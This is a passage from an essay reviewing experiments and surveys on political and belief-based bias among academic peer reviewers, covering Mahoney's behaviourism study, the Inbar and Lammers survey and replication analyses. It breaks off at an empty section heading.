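Al-Gharbi contrasts the small gap in grades with what he calls compelling evidence of ideological discrimination elsewhere, including in admissions to doctoral programmes. But *Political Bias in the Graduate Admissions Process* (2014), a field experiment by Fosse, Gross and Ma, found no clear evidence of bias against supporters of John McCain. The researchers posed as prospective students and emailed directors of graduate study at leading American departments. Some emails mentioned work on McCain's 2008 presidential campaign, some mentioned work on Barack Obama's, and others mentioned neither. The researchers then compared the replies on measures such as speed and warmth.

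The directors had good reason to think the student was real, which is a great advantage over a simulated task. But answering an email takes almost no effort, so a director could be polite to every enquirer and still prefer liberal applicants when a committee must choose ten from three hundred. Campaign work is also a fairly mild signal. An applicant who proposed a dissertation on the harms of affirmative action would give a hostile committee much more to react to.

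Forscher and colleagues (2019) tested grant reviewers for racial and gender bias in a large randomised experiment. They changed the names on 48 real proposals to the US National Institutes of Health so that the lead researcher appeared to be black or white and male or female. They had 412 scientists review the proposals and found little or no bias. We can't infer that reviewers are also politically unbiased, since they may guard against racial bias far more carefully than against political bias. But the experiment shows that a team can use dozens of proposals, whereas the manuscript experiments on politics each relied on one politically charged study. Someone could run a similar experiment with proposals whose hypotheses favour the left or the right.

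### Why the results might differ

The ethics boards and referees reacted to the content of research, while the directors of graduate study reacted to a line about a student's past. People may tolerate a colleague or student who votes differently and still resist a study that threatens their beliefs. If so, the absence of bias against McCain volunteers doesn't rule out substantial bias against unwelcome findings.

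Graders also work under tighter constraints than ethics boards. A marking scheme rewards a clear argument or the correct use of evidence, and a student can satisfy it while defending an unpopular position. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* similarly argues for standardized rubrics as a check on racial bias among schoolteachers. An ethics board has written principles too, but it must decide how much weight to give a vague possibility of harm, which leaves plenty of room for other worries to influence its decision.

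Evaluators also differ in what they risk. A teacher who gives a good mark to an essay she disagrees with suffers no consequences. A referee who recommends an unwelcome paper helps to get it published, though usually anonymously. An ethics board approves a study in the university's name and may have to defend that decision, so it has a reason to avoid controversy even if its members have no political preference.

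Boards may also judge a proposal by comparing it with others they have recently read. Honeycutt and Weiss describe a study by the psychologist David Levari and colleagues in which lay people acted as ethics reviewers. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the participants began rejecting ambiguous ones that they would earlier have approved. This shift doesn't require reviewers to dislike a topic, but it could affect politically sensitive proposals most if reviewers tend to see them as ambiguous.

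A committee's voting rule can turn a small difference in how members treat two kinds of proposal into a large difference in the committee's decisions. In a study of American boards in the mid-1970s, summarised by the National Academies, about two-thirds accepted majority approval and a quarter required unanimity. If each member of a nine-person board independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a neutral proposal and a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a sensitive one, a unanimity rule would block 37 per cent of the neutral proposals and 61 per cent of the sensitive ones. Majority rule would block almost none of either. Real members talk to each other, so their objections are not independent, and one determined critic might persuade the rest or be persuaded by them.

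## Experiments on beliefs that are not political

Scientists hold strong opinions on many non-political questions, such as whether telepathy exists or whether prizes reduce a child's interest in puzzles. If referees also mark down findings that contradict these opinions, political bias may be one case of a general habit. Several experiments suggest that referees do this, though the best known is small, and most newer ones have tested something slightly different.

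### Behaviourists and rewards

For his 1977 experiment, Mahoney chose 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted the use of rewards to change behaviour. Critics of that approach had begun to argue that rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop, and almost all behaviourists denied this. Mahoney wrote up a fictitious study in which preschool children won toy prizes for solving puzzles. After a six-week break, the children could play with the puzzles again, this time without prizes.

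Each referee received one of five versions at random, all with the same introduction and method. The first had results that suited behaviourists and the second had results that suited their critics. Mahoney made the second by swapping labels and data between two groups of children, much as the 1975 team had swapped activists and non-activists. The third version stopped before the results. The last two had ambiguous results, with a discussion that argued for rewards in one and against them in the other.

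Sixty-seven referees returned reviews. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, where a recommendation of 0 means reject and 6 means accept unchanged. The last column counts the referees who noticed a mistake that Mahoney had accidentally left in the method section, an impossible division of eight children into groups of three.

| Results in the manuscript | Relevance | Method | Contribution | Recommendation | Noticed the mistake |
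|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to rewards | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3 of 12 |
| Unfavourable to rewards | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 14 |
| None | 5.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5 of 14 |
| Mixed, favourable discussion | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 7 of 13 |
| Mixed, unfavourable discussion | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4 of 14 |

Referees who read the unfavourable results rated the same method 1.8 points lower, and the paper 1.4 points less publishable, than referees who read the favourable results. Both gaps are large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. One referee of the favourable version wrote, "I find little to criticize", while a referee of the unfavourable version saw "so many problems with this paper".

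The version without results supplies a baseline that the 1975 experiment on student activists lacked. Its average recommendation, 3.4, is close to the 3.2 for the favourable version, so referees seem to have penalized the unwelcome result more than they rewarded the welcome one. The comparison is imperfect because they may have judged an incomplete paper leniently, and some complained about having to judge one. The versions with mixed results fared worst, whichever way the discussion leaned, and referees rated the discussions themselves only 1.3 and 0.9 on average, so they apparently disliked ambiguity even more than results unfavourable to behaviourism.

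The evidence on method ratings is weak. Each version had so few referees that the gap in these ratings had to reach about 1.75 points to be statistically significant, and it only just did. Estimates that barely reach such a high threshold tend to be too large, because smaller ones would not have been significant. A test across all five versions found a significant difference in recommendations but not in method ratings.

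The figures on the mistake are weak evidence that referees read an unwelcome paper more closely. The difference would not have been significant if one more referee of the favourable version had noticed the mistake. The pattern was also reversed in the two mixed versions, where more referees noticed it when the discussion favoured rewards.

Mahoney then told the referees about the experiment and sent them a questionnaire. Of the 57 who answered, four had been somewhat suspicious and 13 reacted negatively, mainly to the deception. Most reported a mixture of surprise, curiosity and approval, and all of them asked to see the results. Armstrong (1982), in *Is Review By Peers As Fair As It Appears?*, writes that Mahoney later reported that the experiment had led to attempts to have him fired. Armstrong also wrongly writes that referees marked down the unwelcome paper's relevance as well as its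 method, when the relevance ratings barely differed.

### How far referees agree

The questionnaire also asked referees to predict how closely their ratings would match other referees' ratings. They predicted correlations of about 0.7 on every item. Mahoney reports actual correlations of −0.07 for relevance, 0.03 for method and 0.30 for the recommendation, a difference he calls striking.

Those low figures do not mean quite what they seem to mean. His measure, the intraclass correlation, compares differences between manuscripts with differences among the referees of the same manuscript. It can be written as

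(F − 1) / (F + k − 1),

where F is the ratio of the variation between versions to the variation within them, and k is the number of referees per version, here about 13. Mahoney's F for method was 1.35, which gives 0.03. For the recommendation it was 6.69, which gives 0.30. Both match his published values. But all five versions had the same topic and method, so there were no real differences in relevance or method for referees to agree about. Even referees who nearly all gave the topic a 5 would have produced a correlation near zero. The higher figure for the recommendation partly reflects the bias itself, since the versions differed mainly in their results.

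The spread of ratings is better evidence of disagreement. Referees' ratings of the method in the unfavourable version had a standard deviation of 2.4. If half the referees had given the lowest possible rating and half the highest, the standard deviation would have been about 3.

Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* and conclude that referees agree on whether to publish a paper only slightly more often than they would by chance. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) cites a similar result from clinical neuroscience. It also describes an experiment in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, using invented names and less prestigious affiliations. Editors or referees recognised three. The journals rejected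 eight of the other nine, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

Unreliable refereeing could explain most of that experiment's result, which critics often cite as proof of bias towards prestigious universities. A journal that turned down four in five submissions at random would reject about seven of nine papers.

Closer agreement would not prove that referees were fair. Mahoney points out that they could agree perfectly because they share ideological or methodological biases.

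### Why the method ratings moved

In the 1975 experiment, the finding affected referees' verdicts but had little effect on most criterion ratings. In Mahoney's experiment, it also affected the method rating. This difference may not be real, because his result for the method rating only narrowly reached significance.

If this difference is real, the referees' need to justify themselves might explain it. The 1975 referees thought they were trying out an evaluation form with set answers. Mahoney's thought they were advising an editor, and they wrote comments for the author, in one case almost 2,000 words. A referee in that position who wants to reject a paper needs a respectable reason, and a flaw in the method is the obvious one. Among referees who saw clear results, ratings of the method were very closely correlated with the recommendation (0.94). Augusteijn and colleagues describe another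 experiment in which referees were more likely to reject a manuscript without statistically significant results, and often believed that they had rejected it for its design.

Mahoney's referees also had more at stake, because the unwelcome finding threatened methods that many of them used themselves. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (2025) shows that a personal stake can affect ratings of specific qualities as well as overall scores. When authors rated the reviews of their own papers, they scored reviews that recommended acceptance about 1.4 points higher on a 7-point scale than reviews that recommended rejection. They also rated the favourable reviews roughly one point higher out of five on criteria such as the reviewer's understanding of the paper. A behaviourist refereeing an attack on behaviourism may have been influenced by both self-interest and belief in the theory, which are distinct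 motives.

Expertise could have had the same effect. Behaviourists who knew of many experiments in which rewards worked might have taken a contrary result as a sign of a faulty method, whether or not that inference was sound. A psychologist reading a study of student activists would have had much less research to compare it with.

### Telepathy, astrology and homeopathy

Mahoney inferred his referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for and recruited no critics of behaviourism for comparison. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested people on both sides of a dispute. In his first study, advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports as better when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and the effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs.

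His second study was a postal survey of scientists who disagreed about extrasensory perception. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the research, reports that Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 of the parapsychologists (38 per cent) and 39 of the sceptics (30 per cent) replied. Each respondent judged an invented telepathy experiment that reported either positive or negative results. Koehler also varied how carefully the experimenters had chosen targets at random, separated the sender from the receiver and kept the judges blind.

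Both groups gave higher ratings to results that matched their beliefs, so the effect can't be explained by one version being less convincing to everybody, as it could be in Mahoney's experiment. The effect was larger among sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10) and there were only about ten sceptics per version, so this is weak evidence that sceptics are more biased. Koehler recruited through parapsychological and sceptical organisations, whose members probably care about telepathy far more than most referees care about the papers they receive. Since stronger beliefs produced larger effects among the students, the effect may well be smaller among ordinary referees.

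Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, recruited 711 psychologists, far more than Mahoney or Koehler did. Each read one abstract about predicting 40 behaviours, such as drinking alcohol or sharing money. The predictors were either astrological or the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The predictions either succeeded or failed, and the study's quality was low, medium or high. In the high-quality astrology study, for example, three astrologers assessed 187 students, while in the low-quality one a single astrologer assessed 27.

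The psychologists rated astrology studies as better when the predictions failed. The Big Five abstracts are a useful control because they show that the psychologists did not simply prefer failed predictions in general. Armstrong cites a 1970 study of psychologists' credibility by Goodstein and Brazis as further evidence of referee bias.

Astrology is an extreme case, however. In the unsuccessful version, the main astrological factors predicted two of the 40 behaviours, the number expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. In the successful version they predicted 15. Most scientists would suspect an error, a fluke or fraud before believing that result. The experiment shows that psychologists' expectations affect their ratings of quality, but it is weak evidence of how they treat a finding that is unwelcome but plausible.

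Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000), in *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy*, varied the treatment instead of the result. They randomised 398 reviewers to receive one of two versions of a short report on an obesity treatment. One version tested a conventional appetite suppressant and the other tested homeopathic sulphur. According to Geoff Watts in Times Higher Education, they invented a research institute in Vienna to make the report look real, and Garrow, who edited a nutrition journal, sent it out on the journal's headed paper.

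Reviewers rated the homeopathy paper as significantly less important, but their scores on eight aspects, including its method, did not differ significantly. This result is closer to that of the 1975 political experiment than to Mahoney's. It also counts against the idea that referees always criticize the method of a paper they dislike.

In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter responding to Ernst's account of the study, Green objected that Ernst had not considered whether there was any scientific reason to use the unconventional treatment. That is a fair defence of reviewers who doubted the result. It is a weaker defence of low importance ratings, because the bottom of that scale was "trivial even if true", and the discovery would matter a great deal if homeopathic sulphur did suppress appetite. Garrow was surprised that the gap was so small, and he thought a sound trial of an unconventional treatment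 had a good chance of acceptance at an orthodox journal.

### Newer and larger experiments

Researchers still rely heavily on the older experiments. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (2024) cites recent studies of several other reviewer biases, but it cites Mahoney for confirmation bias. Most recent experimenters have varied a paper's statistical significance or its authors' standing, without checking whether the finding matched what each referee believed.

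The closest medical parallel to Mahoney's experiment supports his findings. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a report that found either a benefit or no difference. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, scored the method higher and found fewer errors. Mahoney's accidental result about the overlooked mistake may therefore not have been due to chance. But reviewers may prefer a positive result because it seems more useful or exciting, even if they didn't already believe in the treatment.

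Effects in psychology have been smaller. Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, added an invented abstract to the real submissions to a conference. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, reports that the 127 reviewers scored it about one point higher out of ten when its result was statistically significant (p = 0.039). The sample size and p-value suggest a difference of a little under 0.4 standard deviations, about half the size of the gaps in Mahoney's experiment. Elson and his co-authors doubted that this difference noticeably affected acceptance rates.

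Augusteijn and colleagues found no such preference in a preregistered experiment with 800 academics and students. Statistical significance did not affect ratings of quality, contrary to their prediction, but a larger sample raised them. They had planned a sample large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the null result deserves some weight. However, only 5.9 per cent of the academics they contacted were included in the analysis, and people who read a single abstract for a survey have little reason to defend a favourite theory.

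*Nudging accurate scientific communication* (2023) did measure beliefs. Participants rated their belief in the hypothesis from −2 to 2 and compared experiments that differed in their methods and results. Those with no opinion preferred positive results by 0.37 points. Each step towards belief added 0.29, so the preference would be about 0.95 among the firmest believers, and the firmest disbelievers would slightly prefer negative results. The participants were choosing between experiments, not refereeing a manuscript, but the result suggests that an experiment on statistical significance alone can miss confirmation bias, because the preferences of believers and disbelievers may offset each other.

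No good replication has contradicted the older effects, but nobody seems to have attempted one with several hundred journal referees of known and opposing beliefs.

### Whether politics adds anything

Referees' beliefs can affect the marks they give even on questions with no obvious political side, although the size of the effect is uncertain and not every criterion is affected. Writers sometimes merge this finding with the one about political beliefs. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023), for example, states that reviewers favour findings that support their prior beliefs, theoretical orientations and political views, and treats all three as one pattern.

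Political and non-political bias may be one pattern, but these experiments cannot show whether they are, because none of them compared a political belief with a non-political one. We also cannot compare effect sizes across the experiments, because the referees differed. Mahoney found large gaps, but his referees were specialists defending their own field, while the 1975 referees included people who knew little about student activism. Even if politics had no special influence, Mahoney's behaviourists might have shown the larger bias simply because they were surer of their views.

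A direct test would give the same referees two pairs of manuscripts, one pair on a political topic and the other on a nonpolitical one. Before reading them, each referee would rate how likely each possible finding was. A liberal referee might think it equally unlikely that dialogue meetings make people less tolerant and that a well-known memory exercise makes people more forgetful. If the referee still marked down the first finding more, politics would be affecting the review beyond ordinary disbelief. If the referee marked both down equally, that would suggest that political views matter mainly by shaping what referees expect to be true.

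The same bias may do more damage when the belief is political. In a comment published with Armstrong's article, Martin Starr, the editor-in-chief of *Management Science*, wrote that schools of thought strongly affect referees' judgements, and that a good editor picks referees from all the relevant schools. After an earlier experiment on reviewers, Ernst, Resch and Uher (1992) also advised editors to invite referees with differing views. An editor can usually find both a behaviourist and a critic of behaviourism, but it is much harder to find both a liberal and a conservative anthropologist.

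## Surveys of what academics say they would do

Researchers have also asked academics directly whether they would penalize a paper or a colleague for being conservative, which is much easier than sending out invented manuscripts. A surprising number have said yes, but the figures writers have drawn from a single survey range from 14 to 82 per cent, depending on which question, respondents and answers they count.

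### Four questions for social psychologists

In *Political diversity in social and personality psychology*, Inbar and Lammers (2012) surveyed people on the mailing list of the field's main professional society about discrimination. They asked whether a feeling that a paper took a "politically conservative perspective" would count against it when the respondent reviewed it, and whether the same feeling would count against a grant application. They also asked whether respondents would be reluctant to invite a colleague known to be "politically quite conservative" to a symposium, and whether they would be inclined to vote for the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates.

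Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant "not at all", 4 meant "somewhat" and 7 meant "very much". The headline figures are the shares who chose 4 or higher. The table also gives the figures for liberals alone and the answers respondents expected from others in their department.

| Decision | All respondents, 4 or higher | Liberals, 4 or higher | Liberals, 2 or higher | Expected of colleagues, 4 or higher |
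|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 18.6% | 21% | 78% | 34.2% |
| Reviewing a grant | 23.8% | 27% | 82% | 36.9% |
| Symposium invitation | 14.0% | 15% | 56% | 29.6% |
| Hiring | 37.5% | 43% | 82% | 44.1% |

The more liberal respondents were, the more willing they said they were to discriminate. The correlation was 0.32 for papers and 0.44 for hiring.

Inbar and Lammers conclude that academics are most willing to discriminate in the most important decisions, such as grants and hiring. But the hiring question also differs from the others because the two candidates are equally qualified, so a respondent can favour the liberal without passing over anyone better. A reviewer who marks down a paper gives it a worse review than it would otherwise have earned. For refereeing, the relevant figure is the 18.6 per cent, and the average answer to that question was 2.4, well below "somewhat".

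### How 37.5 per cent became 82

The figure of 82 per cent comes from the article in which Duarte, Haidt and colleagues argued for more political diversity in social psychology. They counted only liberals and included every answer above "not at all". Of the 237 liberals who answered the hiring question, 42 chose 1 ("not at all"), and the other 195 make up the 82 per cent.

Most of the increase comes from the lower cutoff. Judging from the separate figures for liberals, moderates and conservatives, about 74 per cent of all respondents chose 2 or higher on hiring. Leaving out moderates and conservatives adds the remaining eight points. Leaving them out is reasonable, since conservatives have little reason to discriminate against conservatives, and Inbar told Inside Higher Ed that the rates for liberals might be a bit higher than his published ones.

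The lower cutoff is harder to defend. On the paper question, 57 per cent of liberals chose 2 or 3, and some may only have been unwilling to say they were perfectly impartial. About one in six conservatives also chose 2 or higher on the hiring question, which would mean favouring a liberal over a fellow conservative. That is only about three people, but it suggests that a low answer above 1 need not indicate hostility. The sociologist Neil Gross told Inside Higher Ed that even "somewhat" is a fairly low bar, but that the numbers were higher than he would have expected.

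Two other results in the data are also 82 per cent. On grants, 82 per cent of liberals chose 2 or higher. Separately, 14 of the 17 conservatives (82 per cent) reported at least a somewhat hostile climate towards their beliefs. Citing "82 per cent" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the question.

### Who answered

Inbar and Lammers ran two surveys on the same mailing list, six months apart. They contacted 1,939 people. The first survey, on political views, drew 508 replies (26 per cent). Only the second contained the questions on discrimination, and 292 people (15 per cent) took part.

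The summary of Inbar and Lammers's paper adds its two samples together to get 800, which may count some people twice. Later writers, including Konnikova (2014) in *Is Social Psychology Biased Against Republicans?* and Peters (2019) in *Implicit bias, ideological bias, and epistemic risks in philosophy*, give that total as the sample for the discrimination figures. The economics blog Econlib (2015) printed a sample of 2,923, more people than Inbar and Lammers contacted. That number is probably 292 with a footnote number 3 run onto the end.

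The response rate was 15 per cent, so the true share of people who would be biased depends mostly on those who did not answer. About 52 people said they would be at least somewhat biased against a conservative paper. The share for the whole list could be anywhere from 3 per cent, if none of the people who did not answer would be biased, to 88 per cent, if all of them would be. Neither extreme is believable, but ordinary assumptions also change the figure a lot. If the people who did not answer were half as likely to be biased as those who did, the share would be about 11 per cent.

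Inbar and Lammers reply that their respondents closely matched the society's membership in age, gender and nationality. They attribute the second survey's lower response rate to its length, since it took ten minutes and the first took three. These are fair points, but a sample can match its population on age and gender and still attract people who feel strongly about politics in their field. Response rates above 15 per cent are also possible. According to Heterodox Academy, 37 per cent of the senior social psychologists whom von Hippel and Buss surveyed about evolution replied.

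A third of the people in the second survey were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Probably few of them had ever awarded a grant or voted on a permanent job, so their answers to those questions were mostly guesses about what they would do later in their careers.

### What the questions left open

*Perspectives on Psychological Science* published several commentaries alongside the survey. One, *Multifaceted Problems* (2012), objected to biased sampling, the effects of question context and missing control conditions. The most obvious missing control is a set of questions about liberals. A referee who thinks papers should have no political perspective would say that a conservative one counts against a paper, but would treat a liberal one the same way.

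Inbar and Lammers anticipated this objection, arguing that a general dislike of politics in research should be as common among conservatives as among liberals, yet liberals gave much higher answers. People who would mark down a conservative paper also tended to say they would avoid a conservative colleague, which a belief that research should be neutral would not explain. Both arguments show that politics accounts for some of the answers, but not how much, and the 18.6 per cent may still include some referees who would be just as hard on a liberal paper.

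The questions on papers and grants also concern a "perspective" rather than an author or a finding. Peters notes that political bias can target people or content, such as arguments and conclusions. A respondent might have pictured an essay in favour of tax cuts, or a careful study that happened to please conservatives. Most referees would distinguish the two, and only the second resembles the manuscripts in the experiments. Inbar and Lammers blur the distinction between people and content when they write of discriminating against conservatives in "reviewing their work", since a conservative can write a paper with no political perspective and a liberal can report a finding that conservatives like.

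The phrase "politically quite conservative" is vague too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock suggested that respondents might have imagined an activist bent on promoting an agenda. Inbar and Lammers could not rule this out, but nobody who commented at the end of the survey mentioned reading the phrase that way.

Embarrassment probably led respondents to understate their bias, since psychologists study prejudice and know that they are not supposed to admit to it. Inbar told Inside Higher Ed that "the questions were pretty blatant" and that he had not expected people to answer as they did. He and Lammers think their figures are more likely to be too low than too high. As evidence, they cite the higher figures for colleagues, about whom respondents could be frank without incriminating themselves.

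Those higher figures may reflect misjudgement as well as frankness. In the first survey, respondents thought the average social psychologist was more liberal on economics and foreign policy than the respondents themselves were on average. Siddiqi, Shaw and Selterman (2026), in *Faculty Attitudes Toward Diversity in their Disciplines*, found a similar error in a national survey for Heterodox Academy. Faculty rated the effect of political diversity on their discipline from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). Social scientists gave it 0.96 on average but expected other scholars to give it only 0.38. People who underestimate their colleagues' openness to political diversity by that much may well overestimate those colleagues' willingness to discriminate.

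### Conservatives who would discriminate

Honeycutt and Freberg (2017), in *The Liberal and Conservative Experience Across Academic Disciplines*, surveyed 618 faculty members from many disciplines at four California State University campuses. They asked about discrimination against conservatives and added the missing questions about discrimination against liberals.

Liberals and conservatives each said they were more willing to discriminate against the other group than against their own. Stevens (2016), in a summary for Heterodox Academy, reports that this held for papers, grants, symposium invitations and hiring, and that both groups were most willing to discriminate in hiring. Honeycutt and Freberg describe the two groups as similarly willing. The opposite preferences of the two groups are better evidence than Inbar and Lammers had against the objection that referees are neutral and simply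 dislike politics in research, because such referees would have objected equally to both sides.

It is also rare evidence about conservative academics, whom the experiments with political manuscripts could not study separately. It counts against the ideas that only the left is biased and that conservatives are more biased. But conservatives who choose a career among liberals may differ from other conservatives, and members of a minority who feel mistreated may say they would retaliate but never get the chance.

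Even if liberals and conservatives were similarly willing to mark down work from the other side, authors would be affected very unequally, a point that *Partisan Affiliation in Political Science* makes about political scientists. Suppose that a fifth of each group would do so, and that an editor picks three referees at random from a field that is 85 per cent liberal and 6 per cent conservative, the proportions Inbar and Lammers found. A right-leaning paper would have a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one hostile referee, compared with 4 per cent for a left-leaning paper.

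The California respondents were also self-selected, and the subject was already in the news. Honeycutt was working on the survey by early 2013, within months of the original paper's publication, as he wrote in CalCoastNews' *Discrimination at Cal Poly?* (2013). On the consent page of a related survey, *Political Diversity Among Psychology Faculty*, he told invitees that he wanted to replicate and extend Inbar and Lammers' findings. People pleased or annoyed by those findings had a reason to take part, and some idea of what their answers would be used to argue.

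### Philosophers

In *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy*, Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) asked similar questions of an international sample of philosophers. Of the 794 respondents, 75 per cent leaned left, 14 per cent leaned right and 11 per cent were moderates. More than a hundred respondents were therefore right-leaning, several times as many as in the survey of social psychologists.

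Daily Nous' *Political Hostility and Willingness to Discriminate in Philosophy* (2019) reports that survey results supported claims that philosophers are politically hostile and willing to discriminate. According to The College Fix's *In papers, grants and hiring, conservatives face discrimination in philosophy departments*, one left-leaning respondent to the survey wrote that they would hate to hire a colleague whose views had racist, sexist, classist or nationalist implications. This objection might not apply to a moderate who favours lower taxes. Other respondents wrote that right-wing ideas fail because they cannot stand up to philosophical scrutiny.

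That last answer is hard to classify as bias or judgement. A psychologist can rate a study's method without liking its result, but a paper in moral or political philosophy is an argument for its conclusion. A referee who has thought about abortion for years and decided that the arguments against it fail will probably find fault with a new argument against it, and may be right.

### Keeping quiet

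Inbar and Lammers also asked respondents whether they faced a hostile climate, were reluctant to express their political beliefs and thought colleagues would discriminate against them. On the same 7-point scale, conservatives averaged 4.7, moderates 3.7 and liberals 1.9. Later surveys of faculty have found a similar divide. In *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), a survey by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, 55 per cent of conservative faculty said they at least occasionally hid their political views to keep their jobs, compared with 17 per cent of liberals.

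Researchers may also keep quiet about what they believe the evidence shows, which is more relevant to science than how they vote. Clark and colleagues surveyed US psychology professors about taboo conclusions and self-censorship, and Siddiqi and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that many scholars fear social sanctions for stating their beliefs on controversial empirical questions. Faculty avoid some topics on which referees have to judge research. FIRE found that 51 per cent of faculty had difficulty discussing racial inequality openly and 47 per cent had difficulty discussing affirmative action.

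Authors who fear hostile referees can be wrong about them, just as faculty are wrong about their colleagues' views on diversity. Inbar and Lammers suggest that liberals fail to see a real problem of hostility towards conservatives. They found that conservatives saw more such hostility in general only because they had experienced more of it themselves. This fits their explanation, but conservatives could instead be generalising from a few bad experiences.

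The 2026 survey by Siddiqi and colleagues gives a more favourable picture, although it did not ask about willingness to discriminate. In a sample of 3,563 faculty at 80 institutions, 62 per cent of those on the left said political diversity improves their discipline, compared with 46 per cent of those on the right. Only 11 per cent of all respondents thought it did harm. The response rate was 7.3 per cent, half that of the 2012 survey on discrimination. These answers don't contradict the earlier ones, because someone can sincerely welcome political diversity and still react badly to a particular paper.

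### From an answer to a review

Many academics have accepted the surveys as proof that discrimination happens. Crawford (2015), in *Political diversity in social psychology*, describes "clear consensus" that it does among the scholars who commented on the article he co-wrote with Duarte and colleagues. But most of the 33 commentaries did not explicitly address discrimination, and two disputed it. Inbar and Lammers were among those who agreed that discrimination happens, a claim that rested partly on their own survey.

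Inbar was more careful with Inside Higher Ed, stressing that the questions were hypothetical and that nobody had reported doing these things. Gross would have preferred to ask what respondents had done in the past year, and he suspected that the answers measured general political animosity as much as anything else. Asking about the past year would exclude people who had never faced the choice, but it would also require others to admit what they had done.

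An answer of "somewhat" also doesn't show how many marks a referee would take off. In the earlier example of a journal that accepts the top 10 per cent of papers, if one referee decides each case and a fifth of referees take a full standard deviation off conservative papers, the acceptance rate for those papers falls to about 8 per cent. If those referees take off a fifth of a standard deviation, it falls only to about 9.4 per cent, and the same survey result is compatible with either.

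Some people who admit to bias may behave better than they predict. Editors expect referees to give reasons, and a referee who disapproves of a paper's politics may still find nothing wrong with it. The field experiment on graduate admissions found no clear bias against McCain volunteers, even though academics in surveys say they would discriminate against conservatives. But Peters cites criticisms of that experiment.

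Other people may be biased without knowing it. Mahoney's behaviourists gave reasons for disliking the paper that contradicted their views, and may have believed all of them. Such referees would answer "not at all" in a survey because they think they object only to the method. The share who admit to bias could therefore be higher or lower than the share who show it. A researcher could find out by putting the survey questions to several hundred referees and, some months later, sending each of them one of two matched manuscripts.

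## Evidence from published work and shared data

Surveys record what academics say they would do to a conservative paper, while journals and conference programmes show which work was accepted. If referees are biased against conservative work, published findings should favour the left more often than unpublished ones do. Conservative papers that survive a harsher review should also be sounder, on average, than left-leaning papers that had an easier one. Researchers have looked for both patterns and found little clear evidence of either. Even a clear pattern could have several causes, because authors choose a question, analyse the data and decide whether to submit before any referee sees the paper.

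### How conference abstracts describe conservatives

Eitan, Viganola and colleagues (2018), in *Is research in social psychology politically biased?*, had raters judge the political slant of a large sample of conference abstracts. The abstracts described conservatives more negatively than liberals. They also focused on explaining conservatism more often than liberalism, for example on why some people oppose welfare but not on why others support it.

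The team also asked scientists to forecast these results. The forecasters correctly predicted the direction of both differences but significantly overestimated their size, and they revised their broader beliefs about bias in the field after seeing the data. Like the faculty who underestimated how much their colleagues valued political diversity, they thought their field was more one-sided than the measurements suggested.

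If a careful study finds that conservatives score higher on some unflattering trait, an accurate summary will be unflattering too, and a rater who reads only the summary can't tell whether the finding is true. The abstracts are also weak evidence about journal referees, who don't choose conference talks. A slant already present at a conference probably comes in large part from what psychologists decide to study. To show that referees add to it, someone would have to rate the papers that journals rejected as well as those they accepted.

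Borjas and Breznau cite a text analysis by Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, which found that the language of published economics articles correlates with their authors' partisanship. Authors choose their own words, so this correlation could exist even if every referee were neutral.

### Whether slanted findings replicate

A finding replicates when another team repeats the study and gets the same result. In *Is the political slant of psychology research related to scientific replicability?*, Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020) examined 194 psychology studies that other researchers had tried to replicate. Doctoral students in psychology, and then an online sample of Americans, rated how liberal or conservative each original abstract was. Whether an abstract leaned liberal or conservative was unrelated to whether the study replicated, and the raters' own politics didn't change that result. The researchers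 found modest evidence that studies with a strong slant in either direction replicated less often.

Honeycutt and Jussim object that at most 24 of the 194 studies leaned either way, which makes the comparison seriously imprecise. If 12 studies leaned left, 12 leaned right and about half of each group replicated, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups would extend 40 percentage points in each direction. Even comparing all 24 slanted studies with the other 170 would leave a margin of about 21 points. The null result does suggest that political slant is not the main reason so many psychology findings fail to replicate, since most of these studies had little or no slant. It is much weaker evidence about research on immigration or race.

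A much larger sample might still miss biased refereeing. Imagine a journal that receives 100 papers with left-congenial findings and 100 with right-congenial findings, where half of each group would replicate. Its referees accept 60 per cent of the left-congenial papers that would replicate and 20 per cent of those that would not, so it publishes 40, of which 75 per cent replicate. They are harsher on the right-congenial papers, accepting 45 and 10 per cent respectively, so the journal publishes 27 or 28, of which 82 per cent replicate.

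Right-congenial papers have lost nearly a third of their acceptances, but the two groups' replication rates differ by only seven percentage points. A researcher would need about 570 replicated studies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the referees had cut their acceptances of sound and unsound papers by the same proportion, both groups would replicate at 75 per cent despite the bias.

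If findings that suit researchers' politics replicated less often than others, that would not show that referees were the cause. Authors may check a result less carefully when they like it, which would make such findings less reliable before any journal received them.

### Studies that nobody published

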